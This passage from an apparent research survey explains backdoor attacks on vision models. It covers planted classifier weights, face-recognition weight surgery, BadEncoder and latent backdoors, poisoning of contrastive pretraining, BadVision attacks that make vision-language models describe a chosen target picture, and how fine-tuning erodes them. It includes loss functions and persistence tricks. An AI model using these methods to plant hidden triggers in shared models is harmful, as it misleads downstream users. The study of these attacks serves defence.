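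An attacker who publishes a tampered classifier has none of these hardware problems. They can write any weight into the file, and it will still be there after the victim restarts the machine.

### What further training does to the planted weight

If the victim keeps the tampered head and trains it further on clean pictures with the extractor frozen, the planted weight stays at 5. The gradient for a head weight is (p_k − y_k) times its feature, as in the first section, and the planted weight's feature, f₃, is zero on every clean picture. A correctly labelled stop sign with the sticker would give a gradient of 0.95 × 1, and training would start to push the weight down, but the victim doesn't know about the sticker and has no such picture. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* explains that in whole networks, too, clean inputs hardly affect the weights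 of neurons that only the trigger activates.

The backdoor can survive training even if the feature isn't exactly zero on clean pictures. If the feature equals 0.1 on all of them, the planted weight of 5 adds 0.5 to every speed-limit score, which training will tend to correct. The gradient for the speed-limit bias is p_k − y_k, and the gradient for the planted weight is 0.1 times that, so under plain gradient descent the weight moves a tenth as far as the bias. If the bias falls by 0.5, the weight falls by only 0.05, to 4.95, and the backdoor is almost intact.

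This protection depends on the training method. Adam, a very common one, rescales each weight's steps separately. A weight with small gradients can therefore move about as fast as any other, but a weight whose gradient is exactly zero still doesn't move.

If the head has more than one layer, the attacker can create a feature that is zero on clean pictures instead of having to find one. Suppose a unit in the head outputs max(0, f₃ − 0.2), and f₃ is 0.1 on clean pictures and 1 on pictures with the sticker. The unit then outputs 0.8 on pictures with the sticker and zero on clean pictures, so clean pictures produce no gradient for the weights into or out of it. Hong and colleagues call the subtracted constant a "guard bias".

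Hong and colleagues tested the guard bias by training their tampered networks for five more passes over clean data. Attack success rates were at least 96% before this training and 88% to 100% after it. Backdoors planted by ordinary data poisoning kept rates of 82% to 100%, so the guard bias helped in most cases but was not the only reason the backdoors lasted. This is only indirect evidence about heads, because the networks were small even for 2021 and the researchers also edited earlier layers in most of them.

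Training can still weaken the backdoor in two ways. One is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If η is the size of the training steps and λ the strength of the decay, then after T steps the planted weight is

5 × (1 − ηλ)^T

If the ordinary scores stay the same, the toy backdoor stops working when this reaches 2. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, that takes about 92,000 steps.

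The other is that the head becomes more confident about ordinary pictures. Let m be the stop score minus the speed-limit score on an ordinary stop sign, which starts at 2. The sticker reduces m by 5, so it changes the answer only while m is below 5. The loss on clean pictures never reaches zero, so without weight decay, training keeps increasing m. When m reaches 5, the head gives "stop" a probability of 99.3% on an ordinary stop sign, and the sticker no longer works, even though the planted weight is still 5.

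Plain gradient descent on equal numbers of the two signs takes about 36,000 steps to do this at η = 0.001. A victim who has 1,317 pictures, as in one of the dental datasets, and uses 32 per step would need more than 850 passes through the data. At η = 0.1, a plausible value for a linear head, 360 steps would be enough. An attacker can plant a larger weight to compensate, so the victim shouldn't rely on it.

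Replacing the head works immediately because the new head has small random weights instead of the planted weight of 5. The new weight on the third feature gets no gradient from clean pictures, so it stays near its random starting value. A trigger that raises the feature to a huge value could still make the new head misclassify, but the attacker would no longer choose the answer.

### Weight surgery on a face-recognition network

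Some last-layer edits need no trigger. Zehavi and colleagues altered a face-recognition network so that it makes mistakes about particular people in ordinary, unedited photographs, without stickers or special glasses. They call the method weight surgery. The network has no class-scoring head. It turns each photograph into a feature vector and compares two vectors to decide whether the photographs show the same person. In this report's terms, they edit the last layer of the feature extractor.

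The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system counts two photographs as a match if the cosine is above a threshold. Training makes the vectors for photographs of one person point in nearly the same direction, and puts the vectors for different people roughly at right angles.

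Zehavi and colleagues define two backdoors by their effect on pairs of photographs. A "shattered class" is a person whose photographs no longer match, so a camera network can't link two sightings of them. "Merged classes" are two people whose photographs match each other, so one could travel on the other's passport. In both cases, accuracy on everyone else should stay almost the same.

Both backdoors use a projection, which removes one direction from every feature vector. If u is a vector of length one, then

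P v = v − (u · v) u

To shatter a person, the attacker sets u to the average direction of that person's photographs. This removes what the photographs have in common and leaves only their differences, such as lighting and pose, which point in many directions. To merge two people, the attacker sets u to the difference between their average directions, which removes what distinguishes them on average and leaves what they share.

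An example with four features shows both effects. Person A's photographs have the features (5, 0, 1, 0), (5, 0, −1, 0), (5, 0, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 0, −1), so A's average direction is (1, 0, 0, 0). Person B's photographs have the same features with the first two numbers swapped. The table compares two photographs of A, (5, 0, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 1), two of B, (0, 5, 1, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 1), and one of each person, (5, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 1). Suppose the system declares a match above 0.95.

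| Pair | Original | A shattered | A and B merged | Merged and stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of A | 0.96 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Two photographs of B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| One of A, one of B | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Shattering A turns the two photographs of A into (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which are at right angles, and leaves B's unchanged. Merging turns the photograph of A into (2.5, 2.5, 1, 0) and the photograph of B into (2.5, 2.5, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.93, just below the threshold, because the projection has shortened the part that the photographs share without shortening their differences. Zehavi and colleagues correct this by stretching the feature space along the shared direction by a factor of about √2, which restores the cosine to 0.96 in the example.

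Removing one direction barely affects recognition of other people, because the real network has 512 features and a random unit vector has an average squared component of 1/512 along any given direction. Zehavi and colleagues derive that, for an unrelated pair, 1 − cos grows by a factor of about 512/511, an increase of about 0.2%.

The edit needs no training. If the last layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, then P(Wh) = (PW)h, so the attacker can replace W with PW without adding a layer. They need the model's weights and some photographs of the people concerned, but not photographs of anyone else, the matching threshold or the list of people the victim will enrol. They could publish the result as a fine-tuned version of a popular model, since it differs from the original only in the last layer.

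The attack was tested on FaceNet, a widely used face-recognition model, with ten celebrities targeted one at a time. The tampered network classified two photographs of the targeted person as different people 97.02% to 98.31% of the time. Accuracy on other people fell by at most 0.10 percentage points from 99.35%. When Zehavi and colleagues targeted all ten celebrities in the same network, the attack still succeeded at least 96.39% of the time, and accuracy on other people was 98.87%. Several attackers could therefore tamper with the same model without knowing about each other.

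In the merging attack, the network matched photographs of Morgan Freeman with photographs of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time. Three other pairs of dissimilar celebrities gave almost the same result. Merging randomly chosen pairs worked less often, averaging 94.82% on the standard test. On a harder test with a stricter matching threshold, merging succeeded only 77.48% of the time, or 67.52% with a network trained on different data. The shattering attack's success rate rose above 99% with the stricter threshold, so a victim who tightens the threshold to prevent impersonation makes it slightly easier for someone to avoid recognition.

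An attacker can apply the same projection to a class-scoring head by replacing its W with WP, but the change is much easier to notice there. If the attacker removes the direction (1, 0, 0) in the toy classifier, every stop sign becomes (0, 0, 0) and scores zero for both classes. Any test set with stop signs would show this. By contrast, a face-recognition benchmark doesn't contain the person the attacker wants to hide, so accuracy on it stays high. To avoid detection in a classifier, the attacker would need a direction for something rare in the victim's tests, such as one employee within a class called "staff".

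Replacing the head does not undo weight surgery on a face network. If the victim freezes the edited network and trains a new head on its feature vectors, every vector lacks the removed direction, and no choice of head weights can recover it.

### Planting known errors to test robustness claims

Researchers also use tampered heads to check how well defences against adversarial examples have been tested. Developers of these defences usually support their claims by attacking their own model and reporting that the attack fails. It may fail because the model is robust or just because the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate the two explanations by running the same attack on a model with a tampered head, for which they know that an adversarial example exists.

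They keep the extractor and replace only the linear head. For each test picture, they create many slightly altered copies and a few copies altered by the maximum amount the attack may use. They then train a new two-class head to separate the original and its slightly altered copies from the maximally altered ones. If the head separates the two groups perfectly, each maximally altered copy is by construction an adversarial example for the original picture.

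In the toy extractor, suppose slight alterations of a stop sign give vectors between (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0.1), and one maximal alteration gives (2, 0, 0.3). A head that checks whether f₃ − 0.2 is positive separates them. As with a backdoor, this is possible only because the extractor gives the two kinds of picture different features. Zimmermann and colleagues skip any picture for which they find no perfect head. This should be uncommon when there are few copies, because a linear head with d features and a bias can fit any labels on d + 1 pictures if their feature vectors are affinely independent.

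The original attack then has to find an adversarial example in the new classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of pictures. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

Against one of those two defences, the original attack found the planted error only 4% of the time, because a bug let part of the model keep changing during the attack. Once the bug was fixed and the attack ran longer, it found the planted error every time. The defence's accuracy under attack then fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence included a detector for adversarial examples, but the original attack ignored the detector. An attack that took it into account lowered accuracy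 from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the developers aimed an otherwise sound attack at the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because its classifiers make no mistakes on the original pictures. In the other, the planted errors were so common that random guessing found them more than 75% of the time. Failing the test doesn't prove a defence is weak either, since four improved attacks failed it and still broke the defences they targeted.

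These heads would make poor backdoors because each one works for only a single picture and no longer performs the original task. An attacker who wanted errors on a few chosen pictures would also have to keep the head accurate on all the ordinary ones, which leaves far less freedom in choosing the weights.

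## How does a tampered feature extractor mislead a head trained on clean data?

Replacing the supplied head with a newly trained one removes any weights the attacker planted there, but a tampered extractor can still cause errors. The attacker alters the extractor so that an input with the trigger gets the same feature vector as an input from the target class. The victim then freezes the extractor and trains a head on clean, correctly labelled data. The head learns to give the target label to that feature vector, so it gives the same label to every input with the trigger.

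### The feature-matching argument

Let f′ be the tampered extractor, h the victim's head and x* an input with the trigger. Let r be a reference input, which is an ordinary example of the target class that the attacker has chosen. The head receives only the feature vector, never the picture itself, so

if f′(x*) = f′(r), then h(f′(x*)) = h(f′(r))

This is true of every head, because x* and r give the head the same input, and a function has only one output for each input. The number of layers, the training data and the length of training make no difference, and the head doesn't have to be a neural network. Any head that classifies r correctly also assigns x* to the target class.

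In the running example, suppose the attacker's extractor treats ordinary signs as before but maps every stop sign with a sticker to (0, 2, 0), the vector of a speed-limit sign. The table shows the probability of "speed limit" under two heads the victim might train. The first head has the rows used earlier, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The second, trained longer, has (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0).

| Picture | Feature vector | Head with weights of 1 | Head with weights of 2 |
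|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | (2, 0, 0) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Speed-limit sign | (0, 2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Stop sign with sticker | (0, 2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Longer training could eventually overcome the planted weight in the previous section, but here it makes the wrong answer more confident, because the victim's own speed-limit pictures train the head to classify (0, 2, 0) as a speed limit. The victim can't detect the tampering from clean accuracy either, because the genuine and tampered extractors give identical vectors for ordinary signs, so the victim would train the same head on both.

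Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, state the argument as a lemma that applies to a match at any frozen layer. They add that the backdoor should succeed about as often as the finished classifier recognises the target class.

The argument rests on three assumptions, any of which can be false: the two vectors match closely enough, the victim's task includes the target class, and the head classifies the reference input correctly.

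### What a trigger does without a match

The attacker in the *BadNets* transfer experiment doesn't match features. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored classifier for three classes of American traffic sign. Then, acting as the victim, they kept its convolutional layers (the feature extractor) and trained three new layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes.

| Extractor from | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
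|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered the tampered network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the untampered network. The attack therefore still worked after the head was replaced, but the classifier still recognised most of the signs it could recognise without the trigger, and the attacker could not control which wrong answers it gave.

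The backdoored network had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that responded only to the trigger, and they still did in the Swedish classifier. These neurons are like the toy extractor's third feature, for which a new head keeps its random starting weights. Suppose the sticker changes a stop sign's vector from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 5). If those weights are −0.2 for "stop" and 0.3 for "speed limit", the scores become 1 and 1.5, and the classifier wrongly chooses "speed limit". If the two weights are swapped, the scores are 3.5 and −1, and the classifier still chooses "stop".

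Gu and colleagues strengthened the attack by amplifying the response of these neurons. One version lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The triggered-sign result is the source of the 25% drop in the paper's abstract. The strongest version lowered accuracy to 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones. A victim who knew what accuracy to expect might well have rejected this version.

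### How close the match has to be

Two different pictures rarely get exactly the same vector from a real extractor. Let δ be the difference f′(x*) − f′(r). With a linear head, the target class's lead over another class k changes by (w_t − w_k) · δ between the two inputs, where w_t and w_k are the two classes' rows of weights. If z_t and z_k are their scores on the reference input, the target class stays ahead whenever

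‖δ‖ < (z_t − z_k) / ‖w_t − w_k‖

In the toy classifier with weights of 1, the lead on a speed-limit sign is 2 and the difference between the rows is (−1, 1, 0), which has length 1.41. Any vector less than 2/1.41 = 1.41 from (0, 2, 0) is therefore classified as "speed limit". For example, (0.5, 1.6, 0.3) is 0.71 away and scores 1.6 for "speed limit" against 0.5 for the other class. An approximate match fools any head that recognises the reference input by a comfortable margin, though not every possible head, as an exact match would.

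In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a trigger that is one particular, unmodified input the attacker knows in advance, such as the image of a certain patient's skin lesion. They changed a small share of the extractor's weights so that the input's most important features approximately matched those of an example from the target class.

The attack succeeded in 98% of attempts on a skin-cancer classifier, 97% on face recognition and 96% on speech recognition. Clean accuracy on the victims' tasks changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Each attempt used a different chosen input, so these figures cannot be compared with the success rate of one trigger applied to many pictures. Slightly noisy or blurred copies of the chosen input usually worked too, which matters because two photographs of the same lesion are never identical.

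Yujie Ji and colleagues also tried different heads on the skin-cancer extractors. Attack success rates ranged from 80% to 99%, and 73% of the tampered extractors fooled all three alternative heads. An exact match in features would have fooled all three, but most of these victims also retrained the extractor, so the head may not explain every failed attack. The researchers suggest that the attack works across different heads because most heads are simple and behave almost linearly, so shifting the features towards the target class shifts the scores in a similar way.

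In their one test with a frozen extractor, on speech, every attempt succeeded. But accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than with full fine-tuning, so a victim would have had good reason not to freeze the extractor.

### BadEncoder's three loss terms

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, turned feature matching into a training objective. The attacker starts with a clean extractor f and trains a copy, f′, on unlabelled pictures and at least one reference picture. The objective has three terms, each using the cosine from the previous section:

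L₀ = −average of cos(f′(x*), f′(r))

L₁ = −average of cos(f′(r), f(r))

L₂ = −average of cos(f′(x), f(x))

total loss = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

x is an ordinary picture, x* is the same picture with the trigger, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Each term reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors it compares point the same way. L₀ moves the feature vectors of triggered pictures toward that of the reference. L₁ keeps the reference's feature vector close to the one the clean extractor produced, and L₂ does the same for ordinary pictures. Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time.

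| Term removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 76.18% |
| L₀ | 9.48% | 76.48% |
| L₁ | 59.15% | 75.85% |
| L₂ | 9.09% | 50.08% |

Without tampering, the success rate was 10.38% and clean accuracy was 76.14%. Removing L₀ leaves no backdoor, since nothing ties the trigger to the target class.

The toy extractor shows why the other two terms matter. Without L₁, training could move both the reference sign and the triggered stop signs to (0, 0, 2). They would match, but no clean training picture maps to that point, so the head's output there would be unpredictable. Without L₂, training could map every picture to (0, 2, 0), which satisfies both L₀ and L₁ but makes the extractor useless. The real extractor didn't collapse so completely, but Jia and colleagues attribute the failed attack to features so poor that the head misclassified the reference picture.

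Cosine measures direction and ignores length, so two vectors with a cosine of 1 can still produce different outputs from the head. The vector (0, 0.5, 0) has a cosine of 1 with (0, 2, 0), but the toy head gives it a probability of only 0.62 for "speed limit". If the head also had a bias of 1 for "stop", it would classify the shorter vector as a stop sign and the longer one as a speed limit. In practice, differences in length did little to weaken the attack.

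In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained an extractor on CIFAR-10 without labels, planted the backdoor in it, and then trained new heads on clean data for three other tasks. The trigger was a plain white square. Each attack in the table used a single reference picture from the internet.

| Victim's task | Success without tampering | Success with tampering | Clean accuracy without tampering | Clean accuracy with tampering |
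|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 photographs, 10 classes | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| House numbers, 10 classes | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |

The success rates cover all test pictures, including those that already show the target. The untampered classifier's rate for house numbers is high because the target, "one", is the most common digit. The tampered classifier gave another answer on only 0.86% of triggered house-number pictures, so the trigger must have worked on at least 98.6% of those that the untampered classifier would have labeled as a different digit.

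The tampered extractor raised clean accuracy on house numbers by almost 11 percentage points, so a victim choosing between the two extractors on accuracy would have picked the tampered one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the features for these cluttered pictures.

The attacker doesn't need the original training data. When Jia and colleagues used unlabelled photographs of food instead, the attack still succeeded 98.15% of the time on STL10, 93.27% on traffic signs and 84.80% on house numbers. One extractor can also carry several backdoors. When each of the three tasks had its own trigger, the attack succeeded between 93.35% and 100% of the time.

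The attack also worked on two public extractors, one trained by Google on ImageNet and the image extractor of OpenAI's CLIP. With trained heads, the attack's success rate was at least 98.93%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points. All these extractors date from 2021 or earlier.

CLIP can also classify pictures without a trained head, in what is called zero-shot classification. A second network turns sentences such as "A photo of a truck" into vectors, and the classifier picks the sentence whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The sentence vectors serve the same role as the rows of W, so the feature-matching argument applies to them too. Jia and colleagues changed only the image extractor, and their zero-shot attacks succeeded at least 99.82% of the time.

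### When the head misclassifies the reference picture

The attacker has to choose the reference picture before the victim trains the head, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. Jia and colleagues repeated the STL10 experiment with three photographs of trucks from the internet.

| Reference picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 99.73% |
| Truck 1 | 11.64% |
| Truck 2 | 0.23% |
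| All three together | 99.24% |

The head classified the first truck correctly and the other two incorrectly. It assigns triggered pictures the same class as the reference, so if it misclassifies the reference, the triggered pictures won't get the class the attacker intended. In the toy example, the attacker might pick a faded speed-limit sign with the vector (1.2, 0.9, 0), which the head classifies as a stop sign. A stop sign with the sticker gets the same vector, so the head correctly classifies it as a stop sign.

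The 0.23% for the third truck is far below the 10.38% that an untampered extractor gives. About a tenth of the test pictures are trucks, so although the attack failed to produce the answer "truck", the trigger must have made the classifier get nearly all of those pictures wrong.

A head with 76% accuracy misclassifies about a quarter of ordinary pictures, so an attacker who uses a single reference runs a real risk that the head will misclassify it. Using several references is an easy precaution, since one correctly classified reference was enough in this experiment. The victim's overall accuracy matters less. After tampering, CLIP's zero-shot classifier for traffic signs was right on only 29.84% of clean pictures, yet the trigger worked 99.82% of the time.

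### Backdoors that wait for their target class

If the victim's task doesn't include the target class, the head still assigns the reference input to one of its own classes, and it assigns triggered inputs to the same class. For example, a head trained only on stop signs and yield signs might classify the feature vector (0, 2, 0) as either. The trigger may or may not cause errors then, but it can't cause the specific error the attacker chose.

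The latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues targets a class that may only be added to the model later. Suppose a company plans to recognise its staff with a model that someone else trained on celebrities. The attacker wants to pass as one employee, who is not a celebrity and so is not among the model's classes.

The attacker temporarily adds a class for the employee to the model and associates the trigger with the features that an inner layer produces for the employee's photographs. They then restore the original last layer, so the released model can again name only celebrities, whatever picture it is shown. But the earlier layers still produce the employee's features for faces with the trigger.

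When the company trains a new head, it adds the employee as a class, using clean photographs of them. The head learns to associate those features with the employee's name, which completes the backdoor. The backdoor is dormant, meaning it is inactive in the released model and becomes active after fine-tuning.

The training objective has two terms:

loss = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ D(F_K(x*), φ)

The first is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the model accurate. In the second, F_K(x*) is the output of layer K for a triggered picture, φ is the typical output there for the target class, and D is the mean squared difference between them. D depends on the length of these vectors as well as their direction, unlike the cosine similarity in BadEncoder.

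The match is at layer K, so the attack works only if the victim freezes at least the first K layers. The attacker can encourage this in the model's instructions, since honest publishers also recommend which layers to freeze. The attack failed completely when the victim retrained earlier layers.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack with at most 50 pictures of the target class.

| Victim's task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, tampered model | Clean accuracy, clean model |
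|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| American traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The loss of 5.6 percentage points on faces might have worried a victim who had a clean model to compare against. With only one picture of the target, the attack's average success rate fell to between 46.6% and 92.4%, and it was lowest on the smallest network, which was for digits.

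These pictures came from the same collections as the victim's data, which makes the attack easier. In more realistic tests, the researchers photographed American stop signs with smartphones and planted a backdoor in a model for German signs. The backdoor succeeded 100% of the time after transfer to American signs. For iris recognition, they cropped the target's eyes from headshots found online, and the attack worked 90.8% of the time.

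An attacker can also plant backdoors for several possible targets in one model. Yao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who targets likely future presidents and waits for an election. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three politicians and fell to 60% with nine.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, removed the need to bet. They trained the extractor together with a second network, the generator G, which turns any picture r into a small pattern. The aim is

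h(f′(x with the pattern G(r))) = h(f(r))

for any head h. To get a new wrong answer, the attacker gives the generator a picture of the class they want and puts the resulting pattern on the input. They can do this long after releasing the extractor, and don't have to know the victim's classes when they tamper with it.

This flexibility makes the attack much less reliable, because a small pattern now has to convey the features of an arbitrary picture. On a new task with five kinds of flower, the attack succeeded 38.15% of the time, compared with 3.14% for the same patterns on an untampered model. Yu Ji and colleagues excluded cases in which the flower already belonged to the target class. Clean accuracy was 91.56%, compared with 91.70% for the untampered model. On the original 1,000-class task, with the head left in place, the attack succeeded 50.27% of the time. The classifier recognised only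 72.38% of ordinary pictures in that task, and the attack works poorly when the target is a picture the classifier can't recognise.

### Poisoning the extractor through its pretraining data

An attacker can produce a tampered extractor without editing its weights directly. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studies extractors like CLIP's, which learn from captioned pictures on the internet through contrastive learning. This training raises the similarity between a picture's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowers the similarity between mismatched pairs.

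The attacker contributes pictures that have little in common except one small patch, with captions describing the target class. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the image extractor produce a vector close to the captions' vectors when the patch is present. Training could instead change the captions' vectors, but the captions are all different, so changing the response to one patch is simpler.

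Poisoning 300 of 3 million training pairs, or 0.01%, gave an attack success rate of about 50% against zero-shot classifiers. The features of two triggered pictures had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary pictures. The ordinary training objective produced this similarity from the poisoned data, without a feature-matching term in the loss.

More clean data gave little protection. An attack with 300 poisoned pairs was about as effective in a dataset of 3 million pairs as in one of 50,000. Larger models were easier to poison. A model with a million weights never acquired the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did. The larger model is only a tenth the size of the DINOv3 extractor in the dental experiments, so the trend may not continue to today's models. The kind of trigger seems to matter less. *CleanCLIP* (2023) found that the attack worked equally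 well with blended patterns and with slight warping of the picture.

The evidence is weaker for a victim who trains a head. Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor could work on the zero-shot classifier but fail on a linear head trained on the same extractor, and they did not explain why. One plausible reason is that a similarity of 0.78 is far from an exact match. A head trained on labelled pictures (50,000 in this case) may learn to use the remaining differences, while the zero-shot classifier's sentence vectors stay fixed.

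*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the attack as making downstream classifiers associate the trigger with arbitrary labels. The survey correctly states that the poisoning changes the feature space and not only the boundary between classes, but the original experiments don't show that every trained head inherits the backdoor.

An attacker can also cause an error on one particular picture without a trigger. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, 40% of the zero-shot classifiers gave that picture the label the attacker had chosen from 1,000. The trained linear head was vulnerable whenever the zero-shot classifier was.

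### Object detectors and vision-language models

A classifier usually gets one feature vector for the whole picture. An object detector uses features from many separate regions because it has to draw a box around each object and label it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* that most backdoors don't survive the change from classification to detection, even when the extractor is frozen.

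An attack counted as successful if the detector drew a false box with the target label around the trigger. Seven older attacks had success rates of 82% to almost 100% in the original image classifier, but none exceeded 9.4% in a detector built on the same extractor, and most were close to zero. In a separate test on an extractor trained without labels, BadEncoder's success rate was 73.71% for classification and 0.40% for detection.

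Liu and colleagues blame the usual practice of pasting the trigger onto ordinary photographs, which teaches the extractor to link the target class to the trigger and its background together. An object detector processes the trigger more or less alone. The Pre-trained Trojan attack therefore trains the extractor on the trigger against a blank background and gives the trigger some of the target class's texture, such as that of a banana.

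This raised the success rate in the detector to 88.20%. Pasting the same textured trigger onto ordinary photographs instead gave a success rate of only 20.35%. The new attack was weaker in harder settings, succeeding 37.60% of the time on the extractor trained without labels and 53% to 56% on two larger models. Its success rate was only 10% to 12% on two detectors that estimate cars' positions in three dimensions.

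Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text, are more exposed to feature matching. Many of them connect an existing image extractor to a language model, and two widely used ones, LLaVA and MiniGPT, kept the extractor frozen throughout training. When the extractor is frozen, the rest of the system takes the place of h in the argument. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models*, tampered with only the extractor and assumed no knowledge of the language model.

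The BadVision attack tampers with a feature extractor so that pictures containing a trigger produce features that match those of one target picture. The trigger is a faint noise pattern that people can't easily see. The language model then describes the target picture, whatever the real one shows. It can also answer further questions about the target scene, so its wrong output isn't limited to a fixed phrase. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time and caused a relative error of 77.6% across eight tests of visual understanding.

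BadVision needs a much closer match to the target features than an attack on a classifier does. The systems it attacks use the extractor's internal outputs, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers per picture, while a classifier might use 512. A vector can mislead a classifier just by falling on the target class's side of a boundary, but to produce a false description it must also encode details such as colour and setting.

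An attacker who only poisons the pretraining data has less control than one who trains the extractor directly. Liu and Zhang tried Carlini and Terzis's attack on two CLIP extractors and measured how similar triggered pictures became to one target picture. On photographs from a standard collection, the average similarity rose from 0.120 to 0.126 with one extractor and from 0.232 to 0.265 with the other. To get a close match, they had to train the extractor on its feature vectors, as BadEncoder does.

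CLIP's extractor dates from 2021, and there seem to be no published measurements of these attacks on extractors from DINOv3's generation. The feature-matching argument holds for any frozen extractor, but we can't use it to predict how hard it would be to achieve a close match in a newer one, or how much the attack would reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

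## Does the backdoor survive when the victim retrains the whole model?

Full fine-tuning can completely erase a backdoor designed for a frozen extractor, but some recent attacks survive it. Feature matching works only if the extractor in the finished classifier gives a triggered picture and the reference picture the same feature vector. Full fine-tuning changes the extractor's weights, and the two vectors can drift apart because the victim's clean data contain no triggered pictures that would keep them together.

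The latent backdoor is the clearest example of a backdoor that fails after full retraining. Yao and colleagues planted one at the 14th layer of a 16-layer face-recognition network. Its success rate fell to 0% when the victim retrained any earlier layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latent backdoor's success rate falls from 99% to 0% when the victim retrains all layers.

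Yao and colleagues doubted that retraining more layers would help many victims, because doing so on the same small dataset also lowered accuracy on clean faces. In the dental experiment from the first section, however, full fine-tuning was the most accurate option.

### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

Let θ be all the model's weights and L_c the loss on the victim's clean pictures. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, the average loss on triggered pictures with the target class counted as the correct answer. A low L_b means the backdoor works well. Every training step can change L_b, even though the victim never calculates it.

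Write g_c and g_b for the gradients of the two losses. A plain training step of size η on clean data changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_c. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights, so

change in L_b ≈ g_b · (−η g_c) = −η (g_b · g_c)

The inner product g_b · g_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the clean step lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the backdoor loss, as with the planted head weight whose feature was zero on every clean picture.

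Both outcomes are possible in the toy classifier. Suppose the tampered extractor computes a score t for how closely any part of a picture resembles the sticker, with t = 1 for the sticker itself. It then subtracts a × t from the first feature and adds a × t to the second, where the attacker has set the weight a to 2. A stop sign with the sticker gets the vector (0, 2, 0), as before. Now suppose some of the victim's clean pictures have a patch of glare that looks slightly like the sticker, with t = 0.1. The table shows what happens if a is the only weight that changes.

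| Clean picture | Feature vector | Clean gradient for a | Backdoor gradient for a | Product | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with glare | (1.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.034 | −0.238 | −0.0080 | Weakens it |
| Speed-limit sign with glare | (−0.2, 2.2, 0) | −0.017 | −0.238 | 0.0040 | Strengthens it |

On the stop sign, the glare adds to the wrong class's score, so training lowers a. With η = 1, a falls to 1.97 and the backdoor loss rises from 0.127 to 0.135, matching the predicted rise of 0.008. On the speed-limit sign, the glare adds to the correct class's score, so training raises a to 2.02 and the backdoor loss falls to 0.123.

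If the victim has equal numbers of the two pictures, the stop signs have more influence, because the classifier's predictions for them are less confident and their gradients are larger. Training then gradually reduces a, and the sticker stops working when a reaches 1. At η = 0.1 this takes about 1,650 steps. If the glare resembled the sticker only half as closely, it would take about four times as long. Clean data can therefore erase a backdoor, but this may be very slow if none of the data closely resembles the trigger.

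The first-order formula holds only close to the starting weights, because both gradients change as the weights move. For an exaggerated step of η = 30 on the stop sign with glare, the formula predicts that the backdoor loss will rise by 0.24, but it rises by 0.57 and the sticker no longer works. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of small steps, and the inner product can change sign along the way. The backdoor loss can also rise for a long time before any answer changes, so it isn't a direct measure of the attack success rate.

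### BadCLIP++ and its forgetting bound

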